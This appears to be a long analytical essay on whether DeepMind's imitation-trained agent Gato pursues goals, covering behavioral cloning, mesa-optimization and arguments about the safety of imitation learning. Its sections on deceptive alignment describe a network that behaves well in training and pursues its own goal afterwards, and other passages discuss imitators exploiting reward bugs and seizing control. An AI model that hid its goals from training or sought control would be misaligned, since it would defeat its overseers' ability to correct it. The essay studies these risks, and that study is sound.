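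In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and some pushes are irreversible, so a single mistake can make the puzzle unsolvable. A source agent that solves these puzzles avoids pushes that would cause trouble many moves later. A network that predicts that agent's moves one at a time will often be wrong unless it somehow takes the later trouble into account. Memorized patterns may be enough for common layouts, but for unfamiliar ones some form of looking ahead might be the best way to predict the next move. Training on single steps therefore doesn't imply that the network considers only single steps. Gato's average of 68 on Sokoban is compatible with both memorization and looking ahead.

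The two sides also disagreed about whether Gato can learn at run time. The skeptic pointed out that Gato's weights don't change without training data and that Gato generates none. The other side replied that a model with frozen weights can still learn in context, meaning that its input changes its behavior. Language models do this, and Gato's training data included Meta-World and Procgen, which researchers use to study how agents adapt to new tasks. The skeptic answered that Gato would soon lose anything it learned this way because its context window holds about a thousand tokens.

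The skeptic has the better case on this point, at least for Gato. Reed and colleagues wrote that the agent could ideally learn a new task from demonstrations in its prompt, but that hardware memory limits kept the context window too short to hold an informative one. They instead fine-tuned the agent's weights on recordings of the new task. The Meta-World data is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it came from an agent trained on the same 50 tasks. Such recordings mostly show practiced behavior rather than an agent working out an unfamiliar task.

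The skeptic did expect larger versions of Gato to keep improving steadily, but thought that the recordings would have to grow too and would contain most of the intelligence. Methods that can experiment and plan, as the agent Dreamer does, would eventually improve faster. One participant thought that teaching a system like Gato to do AI research would require detailed recordings of researchers at work over weeks or months, which few people would make. The same thread contains a forecast, at 95% confidence, that nobody would build a Gato 100 times larger, because it would be too hard to produce and developers would have to get training data another way.

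Robot policies have developed roughly along those lines. π0.7 is only about four times Gato's size, and vision-language-action models are trained on images and text as well as robot recordings. Language models have grown far larger, but they are not scaled-up versions of Gato either, because their developers now also train them with reinforcement learning.

### One agent or a drive full of models

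A machine-learning researcher in the same discussions was unimpressed for a different reason. Gato had clearly compressed its source agents' policies into one network, a process called distillation, but the researcher saw no sign that it had done anything else. The researcher compared Gato to a cloud drive that holds all the source agents' networks, with a small script that loads the right one. On this view, prompting Gato amounts to choosing which network to load. An engineer still has to fine-tune Gato for a new task, as they would a network from the drive, whereas the researcher thought a truly general system could fine-tune itself.

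The comparison depends on transfer, meaning whether learning one task helps with another. Reed and colleagues held out four control tasks, pretrained Gato on different subsets of the remaining data, and measured how well it then learned the held-out tasks through fine-tuning. Another critic, playing devil's advocate, summarized the results. Fine-tuning was fast if the pretraining data included closely related tasks, as with Meta-World and the DM Control Suite, and slow if it did not. For the Atari game Boxing, every kind of pretraining led to worse performance than training from scratch. Pretraining without any control data helped a little on some tasks. Reed and colleagues suggest that the natural-looking images of DM Lab allow some transfer from image captioning.

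The devil's advocate also guessed that Gato's early layers could identify the domain, and that later layers could then process each domain more or less separately. The domains are easy to tell apart from their tokens. An Atari timestep is a run of image patches followed by a single action, while a simulated arm produces a row of numbers followed by several actions. A member of DeepMind's safety team observed that if a tenth of Gato's parameters went to each domain, each would have over 100 million, which is more than enough for good performance. Gato's scores therefore don't show that its tasks share anything important.

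Defenders gave two main answers. The first was that transfer should appear as such networks grow and train on more tasks, and that a network that generalizes to new tasks is better than any collection of separate models. The researcher agreed that this might happen, but expected a smaller network trained on a few related tasks to make better use of the same resources. The researcher's expectation is more reasonable given Gato's results, but those results are weak evidence because they cover only four held-out tasks and one small network.

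The other answer was that the drive may not exist. People produced the text and captions in Gato's data, and a person can't be loaded from a file. Other source agents may be search programs too slow to run in practice, or networks that have since been deleted. Some rely on information available only in a simulator. The researcher replied that the interesting results were in control, where most of the data did come from reinforcement-learning policies.

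Even so, the control data includes a source agent that could not simply take Gato's place. BabyAI's scripted bot relied on hidden information and would not work for a player without it. Gato did well on BabyAI without that information, so it must have learned to infer much of it from its observations. This is still imitation, but it is more than storing a copy of a file.

Gato also learned from far fewer source agents than it has tasks. For DM Lab, DeepMind trained one agent on 18 tasks and then recorded it on 255 without further training. Gato's training set includes 254 of these, more than two-fifths of its 596 control tasks. A single source agent therefore already had much of Gato's breadth in this domain.

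Comparing Gato to a drive that stores programs would not show that Gato lacks goals, even if the comparison were exact. A drive can contain a chess engine, which searches for winning moves when it runs. The comparison counts against a single goal that Gato carries from task to task, but it allows a different goal in each. It is also inexact. Gato was trained on the source agents' actions and not their internal computations, so it may compute the same actions differently.

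The devil's advocate proposed training a simple classifier to recognize the domain from the activity of Gato's early layers, which would test the guess about signatures. The critic also proposed holding out many more tasks, including some out of distribution, and success on those would have substantially changed their mind. DeepMind has not released Gato's weights, but JAT, Gato's openly published successor, is available for such tests.

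### What the loss rewards

The case for imitation also has a mathematical basis, which requires no guesses about the network's internals. Suppose that in some recorded situation the source agents took action *a* with frequency *q(a)*, and that the network gives it probability *p(a)*. The average loss in that situation is

$$-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a) \;=\; H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

*H(q)* measures the randomness in the recorded behavior, which training cannot reduce. The other term measures how far the network's probabilities are from the recorded frequencies, and it is zero only if they match exactly. The lowest possible loss therefore comes from reproducing the frequencies, including those of mistakes. If the recorded player blunders in 30% of its visits to a position, a perfectly trained network also blunders there 30% of the time.

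Now suppose that the best action never occurs in the recordings. The network computes a score *z(a)* for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient descent changes each score in proportion to

$$q(a) - p(a).$$

For the unrecorded action *q(a)* is zero, so the change is always negative. Training lowers the action's score as long as the network gives it any probability at all. A simple form of reinforcement learning instead changes the score in proportion to

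$$p(a)\left(R(a) - \bar{R}\right),$$

where *R(a)* is the return that follows the action and *R̄* is the average return under the current policy. Say the unrecorded action wins a point, every other action wins nothing, and the network currently chooses it 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning then pushes its score up by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09, while behavioral cloning pushes it down by 0.10. Cloning would push it down just as hard if the action lost the game.

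So Gato's training not only failed to reward good outcomes but also, in the recorded situations, discouraged any improvement that the source agents had not already found. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on the safety of predictive models, similarly concludes that there is no reason to believe pure imitation learning would generalize beyond the level of the humans it imitates. It contrasts this with asking a predictive model what humans would produce under some hypothetical condition, since those humans might be more capable than any in the training data. Gato is a predictor, but its prompt is a demonstration by an existing agent, so an operator has no obvious way to ask it for a better player than those in the recordings.

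The return filter softens the argument, because it changes the frequencies that the network learns. Imagine that a source agent takes a profitable shortcut in half of its episodes, and that the filter keeps all of these but only a quarter of the rest. The shortcut then appears in

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5} = 80\%$$

of the remaining episodes, and the network learns to take it 80% of the time. A network that copies filtered recordings perfectly can thus do better than its source agent's average. But no filter can add an action that nobody recorded.

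The mathematics also applies only to situations in the recordings. Training never directly shaped the network's output in new situations, so that output depends on how the network generalizes from the recorded ones. If the network learned to predict a source agent by representing what that agent was trying to achieve, it might choose actions in a new situation that the agent never took. Supporters of the imitation view sometimes conclude too quickly that a network trained to imitate contains nothing like a goal.

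### Why imitating people might be safe

If training makes a system closely resemble its source, the system is unlikely to do things the source would never do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter use this idea to argue that future systems much more capable than Gato, if they learn to imitate humans by supervised learning, probably won't take total control over humanity and then cause or allow its extinction.

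Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate well, so it will probably neither take control nor let everyone die. They add that training directs powerful optimization at a safe target, being indistinguishable from humans, so anyone who predicts catastrophe should explain carefully how that optimization fails. They rebut six such explanations, and contrast imitators with reinforcement-learning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

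Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is compatible with an imitator that has goals. People pursue goals, so a good imitation of a person would score well on any behavioral measure of goal-directedness. Cohen and Hutter allow that an imitator might need to reproduce human planning, which they call "a bit lazy, pretty high quality", but they see no reason why it would need to plan in a way that leads it to seize every available resource. The paper therefore supports the claim that imitators are safe more than the claim that they are not agents.

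Grilo (2024) posted the preprint to an online forum in April 2024, and a reader there objected that we have no data on what people do when they can dominate everyone else, because nobody has ever been able to. The reader suggested that people may have wanted to take control but lacked the ability. The reader still thought imitation learning was likely safe, but mainly because it seemed unlikely to give AI systems that much power. Another participant replied that subjugation is not extinction, since a ruler needs living subjects to rule and be praised by. The participant added that there would be many imitators at once, and that new abilities tend to spread through an economy before one party can use them to overpower the rest.

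The objection matters most if an imitator gains powers that the people it imitates never had, which could happen if many copies run at high speed. A faithful imitation of one engineer is about as safe as the engineer, but ten thousand fast copies working together are in a situation that no engineer has experienced, and recordings of engineers don't determine what a good imitation would do there. The argument is convincing for systems that act at a human scale, but considerably less so beyond it.

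It also requires imitation that stays accurate over long stretches of activity. If a network matches its source agent on 99% of its actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of matching on 100 actions in a row is only

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

A single wrong action can lead to situations that the source agent would never have entered. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an imitator and proves an upper limit on the probability that it causes any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. The imitator is therefore relatively safe from dangerous events that the demonstrator would have been unlikely to cause. But it learns while it acts and can ask the demonstrator what to do, though it needs to ask less and less often. Gato learns nothing from its source agents after training and cannot consult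 them, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Cohen and Hutter published a later version of their paper in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. Its abstract covers the same six arguments for danger and why they fail.

### When the source agents are not people

Cohen and Hutter's argument applies poorly to Gato, because most of Gato's control data came from reinforcement-learning agents. Training pushed its joystick commands toward what those agents did rather than what a person would do.

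Restated for such a system, the argument is that a good imitator is unlikely to do what its source agent would not do. This gives no cause for concern about Gato, since an agent that has only played Atari games offers no example of seizing power. But Gato is too weak to be a threat anyway. The safety of a more capable successor would depend on what its source agents were like, and human reluctance to let everyone die would no longer be a reason to think it safe.

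If a source agent discovered a bug that yields endless points, its episodes would have very high returns. A filter like DeepMind's would keep those episodes, and training on them would teach the imitator to exploit the same bug. Cohen and Hutter themselves consider sufficiently competent reward-trained agents that plan over the long term a serious danger. An imitator that faithfully copied such an agent's behavior would pose much of the same danger, even though it learned only by imitation.

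BabyAI raises a subtler problem because the bot that generated its data computed optimal actions. Cohen and Hutter briefly consider training data that consists only of such actions, where imitating the source would be indistinguishable from pursuing the goal optimally. They doubt that anyone could construct such a dataset, because humans generally can't recognize optimal actions, but a program can compute them in a small grid world. The BabyAI data therefore fits "do what the bot would do" and "carry out the instruction optimally" equally well. This ambiguity is harmless in a grid world, and the rest of Gato's data contains plenty of imperfect play, which an assumption of optimality would predict badly.

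Some newer game-playing policies, such as NitroGen, do imitate people. Cohen and Hutter's argument seems to fit them better, but people behave differently in games than they do elsewhere. Conquering the whole map is ordinary in a strategy game, and a good imitator would do it too. The safety of such a system then depends on whether it can tell a game from the real world. Reed and colleagues raised the same concern about Gato, warning that fighting behavior from arcade games might transfer to the wrong context.

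Leading language models have moved away from pure imitation. According to Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, all cutting-edge language models are now reinforcement-learning agents that start from a purely predictive model and are penalized for straying too far from it. Cohen and colleagues show that this penalty does not reliably keep an advanced agent safe, even when the predictive model imitates a policy that people trust.

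Robot policies remain closer to Gato, though the line between imitation and reward training is blurred there too. Cohen and Hutter suggest that regulators could safely treat imitation learners differently from long-term planning agents. A rule based only on the final stage of training would classify π0.7 as an imitation learner, regardless of what the reward-trained agents it learned from had learned to do.

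## The view that imitating goal-seekers produces a goal-seeker

Most of the agents Gato was trained to imitate had learned, through reward, to score points, reach places or move objects. Some people expect that a network trained to predict such agents will also pursue goals, because doing so may be the most efficient way to predict an agent that pursues them. If they are right, purely supervised training can produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective.

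### Compression

1. A network of limited size cannot store a separate response for every situation in a large and varied set of recordings.
2. When the source agents pursue goals, a procedure for working out how to reach a goal takes up less room than a list of their responses.
3. Training favors whatever predicts the recordings best within the network's limits.

Therefore, given enough varied tasks, training will produce a network that works out how to reach goals.

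Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A turn-by-turn route through a long maze is a lot to store, while a general path-finding procedure is short and works in any maze. Training with a strong bias toward short programs might therefore produce the general procedure even if the data contains only one maze.

They also offer a toy model, which measures optimization in bits. One bit of optimization cuts the set of candidate policies in half. Training has *P* bits to spend. It can spend *f(x)* of them on giving the network the ability to do *x* bits of searching for itself at run time, and the rest on tuning the network's responses directly. If the environment consists of *N* instances that each need a different policy, the tuning has to be divided among them, while the search ability is fully available in each. Every instance then receives

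$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits, and the model assumes that training chooses the *x* that makes this largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives *f′(x) = N*, so more search ability is worth having until one further bit costs *N* bits of training.

Suppose one bit of search ability takes 100 bits of training and gives every instance one bit of improvement. With 10 instances, using those 100 bits for tuning instead would give each instance 10 bits, so tuning is better. With 596 instances, the number of Gato's control tasks, tuning would give each only about 0.17 bits, so search is about six times better.

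The 100-bit figure is invented, and Hubinger and colleagues call many of the model's assumptions questionable. They also admit that *N* is vague. It is far larger than 596 if every Sokoban layout counts as an instance, but smaller if Meta-World's 50 tasks count as variations on moving one arm.

Besides varied tasks, Hubinger and colleagues discuss several other conditions that could make a mesa-optimizer more likely. Gato meets only some of them.

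| Condition | Why it would favor search | Does Gato meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks | Search can adapt to each new case | Largely: 596 control tasks, some with random layouts |
| Preference for simple solutions | A short search procedure can produce complex behavior | Partly: networks tend to fit simple functions, but Gato has plenty of room |
| People in the data | People plan, so predicting them may take planning | Weakly: people wrote the text, but programs produced most of the control data |
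| Large, flexible network | It can represent more kinds of algorithm | Partly: many weights, but a fixed number of steps |
| Reachability by small improvements | Gradient descent cannot jump to a distant solution | Unknown |
| No shortage of computing steps | Search takes time | No: 24 layers per token |
| Memory for intermediate results | A search can continue from one step to the next | Barely |
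| No search built in by the designers | Built-in search makes learned search less useful | Yes |

When Gato processes a token, it can use what it computed for earlier tokens as memory, but only by passing that information up to a higher layer, so the longest chain of computation is still 24 layers. A new chain can start only from an action that the program has sampled and added to the sequence. Training pushes those actions to match the source agent's, which leaves little room to use them for storing intermediate results.

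The best reply to the compression argument is that Gato may not need to compress so much. *Gato's Generalisation*, the devil's advocate's critique from 2022, compares Gato with DQN, an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games by reinforcement learning. DQN used a separate network for each game, with little more than a million parameters. 596 networks of that size would have about 600 million parameters, half of Gato's total. The comparison is rough, since some tasks may need larger networks, but it suggests that Gato could store a separate skill for nearly every task. The critique predicts that Gato does roughly this and has no general planning core.

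The argument also overlooks heuristics, which are neither search nor a list of responses. A DQN network handles far more frames than it could memorize, so it must compress them, but it may do this with heuristics such as "move the paddle toward the ball". Hubinger and colleagues think heuristics are generally the better solution when developers use much more computation to train a network than to run it, as they did with most models in 2019. Gato fits that description too. Many of the agents it imitated were also networks trained with reward, and they may have used heuristics themselves. If so, even a perfect model of their internals would not contain a search.

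*Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* gives another reason for doubt, specific to transformers. A conventional search proposes a candidate, evaluates it and repeats. This is a short loop in most programming languages, but a transformer uses each weight only once per pass, so ten rounds of evaluation need ten copies of the same machinery in different layers. The essay concludes that search is not a compact solution for such a network, and that gradient descent is unlikely to assemble the copies. Its author abandoned the draft after finding a paper in which simplified one-layer transformers learned a variant of gradient descent, but later decided that the result was too specialized to refute the argument.

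The essay overstates its case when it describes gradient descent as improving one weight at a time. Each step changes all the weights together, though it computes each change as if the others stayed fixed. A transformer could also evaluate several candidates in parallel instead of in a loop. The objection therefore makes a long search unlikely in Gato but does not exclude a shallow one.

A set of tasks may also vary less than it appears to. One commenter in 2022 argued that a network learns the real structure of a task only when the data varies so much that no simpler rule gets the right answers. Programs that generate environments rarely provide that much variation, and Atari games provide very little. Compression is therefore a weak reason to expect search on Atari, but a better one on Sokoban, where the layouts change. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that a simple network that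 learned to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

### Simplicity

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, makes a related argument in his 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*

1. A flexible model that prefers simple explanations will imitate a planner by learning an approximation of its planning process.
2. The approximation will not be exact.

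Imitation might therefore produce a planner whose aims differ from its source's and which seeks power or resources to achieve them. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, but the model infers the same process without the limit. The source does not have to be human, as long as its decisions look like the product of long-range planning.

Cohen and Hutter restate the argument in terms of rules. They argue that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler rule than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator may adopt it where the recorded actions happen to fit. The optimal way to accomplish X may include taking control of everything that could interfere.

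They reply that an imitator has to predict the whole dataset, which clearly shows people acting suboptimally. A model that predicts human behavior in most contexts but perfect optimization in a few is more complicated than one that predicts human behavior throughout. If a slightly different model would fit the data better, training will tend to move the network toward it.

A calculation shows how quickly the data can outweigh simplicity. Suppose "play optimally" takes 100 fewer bits to specify than "play like this demonstrator", and the demonstrator chooses the better of two moves 90% of the time. A near-optimal rule that gives the better move a probability of 99.9% needs an average of

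$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.999} + 0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.001} \approx 1.00$$

bits to encode each recorded move, compared with 0.47 bits for a rule that gives it 90%. The near-optimal rule loses 0.53 bits per move, which uses up its advantage in about 190 moves. If the demonstrator errs only 1% of the time, this takes about 4,900 moves. DeepMind's return filter brought Gato's recordings closer to optimal play, but 4,900 moves is still a tiny part of its training data.

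However, the calculation overlooks the rule "pursue X, but slip one time in ten", which also gives the better move a probability of 90% and is nearly as simple as optimal play. If the slips look random, no model could predict the demonstrator better. Only systematic errors, such as the same blunder in the same kind of position, favor a more detailed model of the demonstrator. Cohen and Hutter's reply is therefore convincing against a perfect optimizer but much less so against a fallible goal-seeker. This does not undermine their conclusion, which is only that imitators are safe.

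Krueger's example of unlimited planning is harder to answer for Gato than for an imitator of people. Cohen and Hutter can point out that no person in the data has ever behaved like an optimizer that takes over the world just to be sure of reaching its goal. Gato's recordings can't provide this evidence, because nobody can seize power with a joystick, whatever their goals. In a short game, a planner that looks a hundred steps ahead may make the same moves as one that looks ten thousand ahead. But training on such games is also unlikely to teach a network how power works outside them.

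Krueger raised three objections to his own argument. First, the person being imitated may base a decision on private information, so an imitator without it arrives at a very different solution. Second, imitation errors may be relatively harmless. Third, developers could restrict training to kinds of models that do not plan. He remained quite uncertain about how much the problem matters.

Readers of *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* debated whether anyone would notice a planner that had gone wrong. One argued that even a fairly simple program, trained to tell the imitator from the person, would flag a violent takeover of the laboratory as something the person would not do, though subtler schemes might be harder to catch. Krueger did not expect developers working to a deadline to have such a reliable check. He later suggested that neural networks learn in leaps, so a network might learn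 to plan before it learned the limits of human planning, and it would be dangerous in between. Offline training makes this less of a worry because the network does not act until training is over, but the danger would remain if developers stopped training too early.

### Subroutines

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky put a shorter argument in a tweet, which Cohen and Hutter reproduce. If a system can simulate a person doing means-end reasoning, which is choosing actions for what they will bring about, then the ability to reason in this way exists somewhere inside the system. Cohen and Hutter turn this into an argument for catastrophe:

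1. An imitator that can simulate people doing means-end reasoning contains a subroutine that does it.
2. The subroutine will probably discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends.

Therefore it will try to gain control.

The tweet includes only the claim about ability. Even that claim is too strong for familiar situations, since a table of expert chess moves reproduces the results of reasoning without doing any. It is more plausible for an imitator that accurately predicts what people do in situations it has never encountered. Hubinger and colleagues make the weaker claim that a system that can reason about optimizers could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize.

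Cohen and Hutter give two replies. The first is that predicting people requires only the imperfect sort of planning that people do. The second, more fundamental reply is that a planning subroutine takes a goal, a set of available actions and an account of what those actions do, and outputs only a plan. They imagine a subroutine that plans how to get computers manufactured by typing emails and using a bank account. No computers get made unless something sends the emails and pays the money, and nobody has shown that any part of the imitator would do that.

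Producing the subroutine's plan would also execute it if the subroutine's available actions were writing values into the memory locations that hold its output. But people don't solve that kind of planning problem when they reason about means and ends, so a model that imitates people would have no use for it.

This reply works less well for Gato than for a text predictor whose output someone reads before acting on it. If Gato predicts its source agent by calculating which movement would bring the red block closer to the blue one, the goal is a stack of blocks, the available actions are arm movements, and the answer is a likely next action. The control program samples that action and sends it to the motors. A new image then arrives, and the network repeats the calculation from the arm's new position. The engineers have therefore supplied the connection between plan and action that Cohen and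 Hutter found missing.

Only the plan for the body that Gato controls is connected in this way. In a boxing game, the network might also infer the opponent's intended next move to predict how the source agent would dodge, but the opponent's plan isn't sent to a motor or joystick. The goal that affects the controls is the one the network attributes to its source agent, with whatever limits that agent had.

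The reply therefore defeats only the takeover argument when the agent controls a body or a joystick. It gives no reason to expect a hidden planner with goals of its own, but a network that plans in order to imitate will still pursue the imitated goal once engineers connect it to the controls. Whether Gato plans at all is still an empirical question.

In 2008, Yudkowsky made an earlier argument in which the inner planner has a different goal, accurate prediction. Very good prediction may require decisions about what to pay attention to, and a planner making those decisions might seize resources in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a planner needs a model of what its choices affect. They argue that the simplest adequate model covers only the computation that leads to the prediction, because the planner's choices have never had a visible effect outside that computation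 before it ended. Their answer fits Gato's training especially well, because the predictions Gato makes in training are used only to compute the loss. At run time its outputs do change the next image, but the weights are fixed by then, so training cannot adapt an inner planner to its new influence.

### Deception

Hubinger and colleagues give the most alarming argument, for an outcome they call deceptive alignment. If training produced a network that had a long-term goal of its own and understood that training would change its weights if it performed badly, the network would have a reason to perform well until training ended and pursue its own goal afterwards. During training, it would be indistinguishable from an honest network. Cohen and Hutter note that the original argument was about reinforcement learning and claimed only that this could happen. They themselves construct the version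 for imitators.

Skeptics doubt that an inner agent would form the necessary beliefs. Predicting the next action does not require it to believe that it will persist after its next weight update, or that its outputs will one day affect the world.

Their other reply is that gradient updates would tend to gradually remove a deceptive imitator's inner agent and reuse its weights for something more useful. Such an imitator must also contain a part that works out what the person would do. In training, the inner agent's only useful job is to approve that part's answer every time, and a constant "yes" would do this just as well. The agent could not prevent its removal, because approving or not approving gives it almost no control over how each update changes its weights.

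The imitating part and the agent might share weights, which would make them harder to separate. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to identify the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording, and then trains only on pictures. Its ability to recognize artists will fade, and they expect an unused ability to deceive to fade too. They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument", partly because it depends on the network's architecture. The argument also assumes that the inner agent is idle. If the imitation is accurate because the agent plans, training would tend to preserve the planning, though not the extra goal.

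Gato is very unlikely to be deceptive. Deception requires some understanding of training and deployment, which joystick recordings don't provide. Gato's text data could include information about training and deployment, but the model's language abilities were rudimentary.

### Scale

Gato's improvement with size encouraged a further argument in 2022 that larger networks will imitate better, that developers will train them on more varied tasks, and that at some point a general way of pursuing goals will predict the recorded behavior better than many separate skills. But larger networks can score closer to the agents they imitate without learning a general way of pursuing goals, so the improvement alone is weak evidence that they will learn one.

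In a May 2022 forum thread, a participant asked what Gato could do if it were 10, 100 or 1,000 times larger (about 12 billion, 120 billion or 1.2 trillion parameters) and its data grew and diversified equally. One commenter gave the 10-fold version an 80% chance of no longer being bad at its tasks. The same commenter put the chance that nobody would build the 100-fold version at 95%, and the 1,000-fold version at 99.9%. If someone did build the largest one, the commenter gave it a 50% chance of handling almost any problem of the scale it had trained on, perhaps after quick fine-tuning.

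The participant who had asked thought the two of them nearly agreed. This participant thought Gato would probably have to grow about 1,000-fold to become a general intelligence limited mainly by the length of its training tasks. The commenter considered that limit severe, because to pursue a goal for years, a network would need recordings of comparably long efforts, such as founding a company or a religion that outlives its founder.

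DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said on a podcast in 2022 that the company was already scaling Gato up. *What will the scaled up GATO look like?* collected predictions about the larger model. One forecaster was 75% confident that it would have between 5 and 50 billion parameters, and 90% confident that it would still play unfamiliar Atari games worse than people. Another expected about a trillion parameters within two years, and thought such a system could learn new games about as fast as people, though probably only with reinforcement learning.

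Computing power was not the main obstacle. Lennart Heim estimated that training Gato took 256 of Google's TPU chips four days, or about 25,000 chip-hours. PaLM, a Google language model from the same year, took about 8.4 million chip-hours, some 340 times as many, on newer chips. Heim suspected that data might be the bottleneck. Robots also need quick responses, which limits the size of the network controlling them, although one forecaster suggested training a network of 100 billion parameters and then shrinking it for robot control.

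The forecast that nobody would build a Gato 100 times larger appears to have held, since robot and game policies that learn mainly by imitation are still far below that size. Someone later commented in *What will the scaled up GATO look like?* that the scaled-up Gato would be Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models. Gemini combines text and images on a much larger scale, but leading language models also learn from reward, as Cohen and colleagues point out, so Gemini's abilities are not evidence of what imitation alone can achieve.

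The same problem affects the forecast about unfamiliar games. Without training on the dedicated game recordings, Gemini 4 Argon did clearly better on Minecraft tasks than the specialized policy Script2Play. This makes it much more plausible that large general models can handle games they have not practiced. But such models have learned from reward and have probably read a great deal about Minecraft.

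The predictions about what a Gato 1,000 times larger could do therefore remain untested. Testing them would require a network of that size trained only on recordings, some of which show goals being reached over weeks or months.

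## The view that the goal belongs to the prompt and the running system

The arguments so far concern whether the trained network itself has goals. Some writers instead attribute goals to the character or source agent that a prompt brings out, or to the whole system of network, control program and tools while it runs. They reason that a trained network is a fixed set of weights that does nothing until someone gives it an input and uses its output.

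### One predictor, many agents

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the idea with a toy encyclopedia. One type of author believes one set of statements, a second type believes a different set, and a third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author, whose type is not labeled. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small language model on them.

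The articles the model then produced looked like the work of single authors. Of these, 31% fit the first type, 33% fit the second, and 36% fit only the third. A linear classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, the model wrote like that type 89% of the time.

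The model as a whole has no coherent beliefs about the toy world, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next. But given the right internal state, it behaves like an author with coherent beliefs. Andreas claims that real language models also sometimes infer some of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far, and that these inferences affect what they write next.

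Andreas draws on several earlier experiments. In one, researchers edited a network's internal representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, and the network then never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out. In another, a language model was given questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. It answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions. Andreas concludes that a good prompt identifies which agent the network should simulate. He also stresses that these experiments reveal only a few narrow aspects of beliefs and goals, and that the model still got 42% of the questions wrong with the Professor Smith prompt.

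Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the same behavior as role play. In their example, a game of 20 questions, a chatbot that agrees to think of an object does not usually settle on one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the player gives up and asks for the object several times, it may name a different one each time. The chatbot does not settle on one character either. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

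Shanahan and colleagues call each such character a simulacrum, and they call the network and sampling program that together generate it a simulator. They credit these ideas to Janus, a pseudonymous writer. In this account, the simulator is like the laws of physics, which govern a student taking an exam, although only the student can know the answers. A simulacrum can appear to have goals, but Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has none. They are describing language models before any training with reward, which makes their account relevant to Gato.

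Offline training could not have rewarded Gato for steering a game toward a dull position to make its future inputs easier to predict. An actor whose one real goal was to predict well might do this. The alternative view that the network is such an actor is therefore an extra hypothesis with no evidence behind it.

Critics of the simulator account object that networks probably don't predict people by simulating their minds, and that a human actor does a lot of thinking that the character doesn't do. Defenders answer that the account describes the sequence of outputs, not the computation behind each token. Shanahan and colleagues likewise take no position on whether the network represents its characters internally, but Andreas does, so his claims are riskier and easier to test.

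### Gato's demonstration as a prompt

Gato seems to fit this account well. With the same weights, it can open a drawer after one demonstration and push a block after a different one, so neither goal belongs to the weights alone. Training also encouraged Gato to use a demonstration as evidence of whose behavior to imitate.

An ideal predictor would use that evidence as follows. Let *g* stand for a source agent at work on a particular task, *c* for everything in the context window, and *a* for the next action. Then

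$$p(a \mid c) = \sum_g p(g \mid c)\; p(a \mid g, c).$$

Suppose that only the drawer and block tasks are possible, and that they are equally likely before the demonstration. The drawer agent starts by moving toward the drawer 90% of the time, and the block agent does so 10% of the time. Without a demonstration, the predictor moves toward the drawer with probability 0.5. If the demonstration is 99 times as likely to have come from the drawer agent, the probability becomes

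$$0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.892.$$

If the predictor treats its own action as evidence of the task, a single sampled movement toward the drawer raises the probability of the drawer task to 90%, even without a demonstration. The arm has then acquired its goal partly by chance, much as the chatbot settles on an object in 20 questions.

Nobody has to choose a goal for Gato in Pong, because the screen is enough to identify the game. In other tasks, a full-length demonstration in the prompt soon drops out of the context window. After that, the goal can persist only through the memory mechanism and the evidence in recent observations and actions. It is therefore more accurate to attribute Gato's goal to the whole running episode than to the prompt.

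The word "simulator" fits Gato less well, because Gato can stand in for an agent but does not simulate the agent's world. A language model that writes a story about a burglar also writes the door, the alarm and the police, and it can continue the story indefinitely without outside input. Gato learned to predict actions but not observations, so something else has to determine what each action does. In Atari that is the game program, and on the robot's table it is physics. Text is an exception, since Gato could in principle write both sides of a conversation.

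This difference affects what kind of agent can appear. A language model's character can succeed because the model writes a world in which the character's plan works. Gato's boxer has to land its punches in a game that Gato doesn't control, so its success is better evidence of competence. But Gato cannot simulate a game to see how it ends before acting. Newer robot policies that also generate future video are closer to full simulators.

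Whether Gato represents its source agent's goal internally is a separate question. Andreas suggests that a desire inside a network would be a part of its state that strongly predicts actions but doesn't depend on what the agent has observed. In the drawer example, researchers could look for a part of Gato's state that stays the same as the camera image changes, and then overwrite it with the value from a block-pushing episode. If the arm then turned to the block, the case that Gato represents a goal would be much stronger.

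### Optimization around the network

A network might also contribute to goal-directed behavior without playing an agent. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay by the pseudonymous Veedrac, argues this through a story. A developer has built a text predictor with excellent intuition but no wants and no memory between runs. Each pass through the network does about as much thinking as a human does in ten seconds. The developer has tuned it to give helpful answers and believes that its limitations make it safe.

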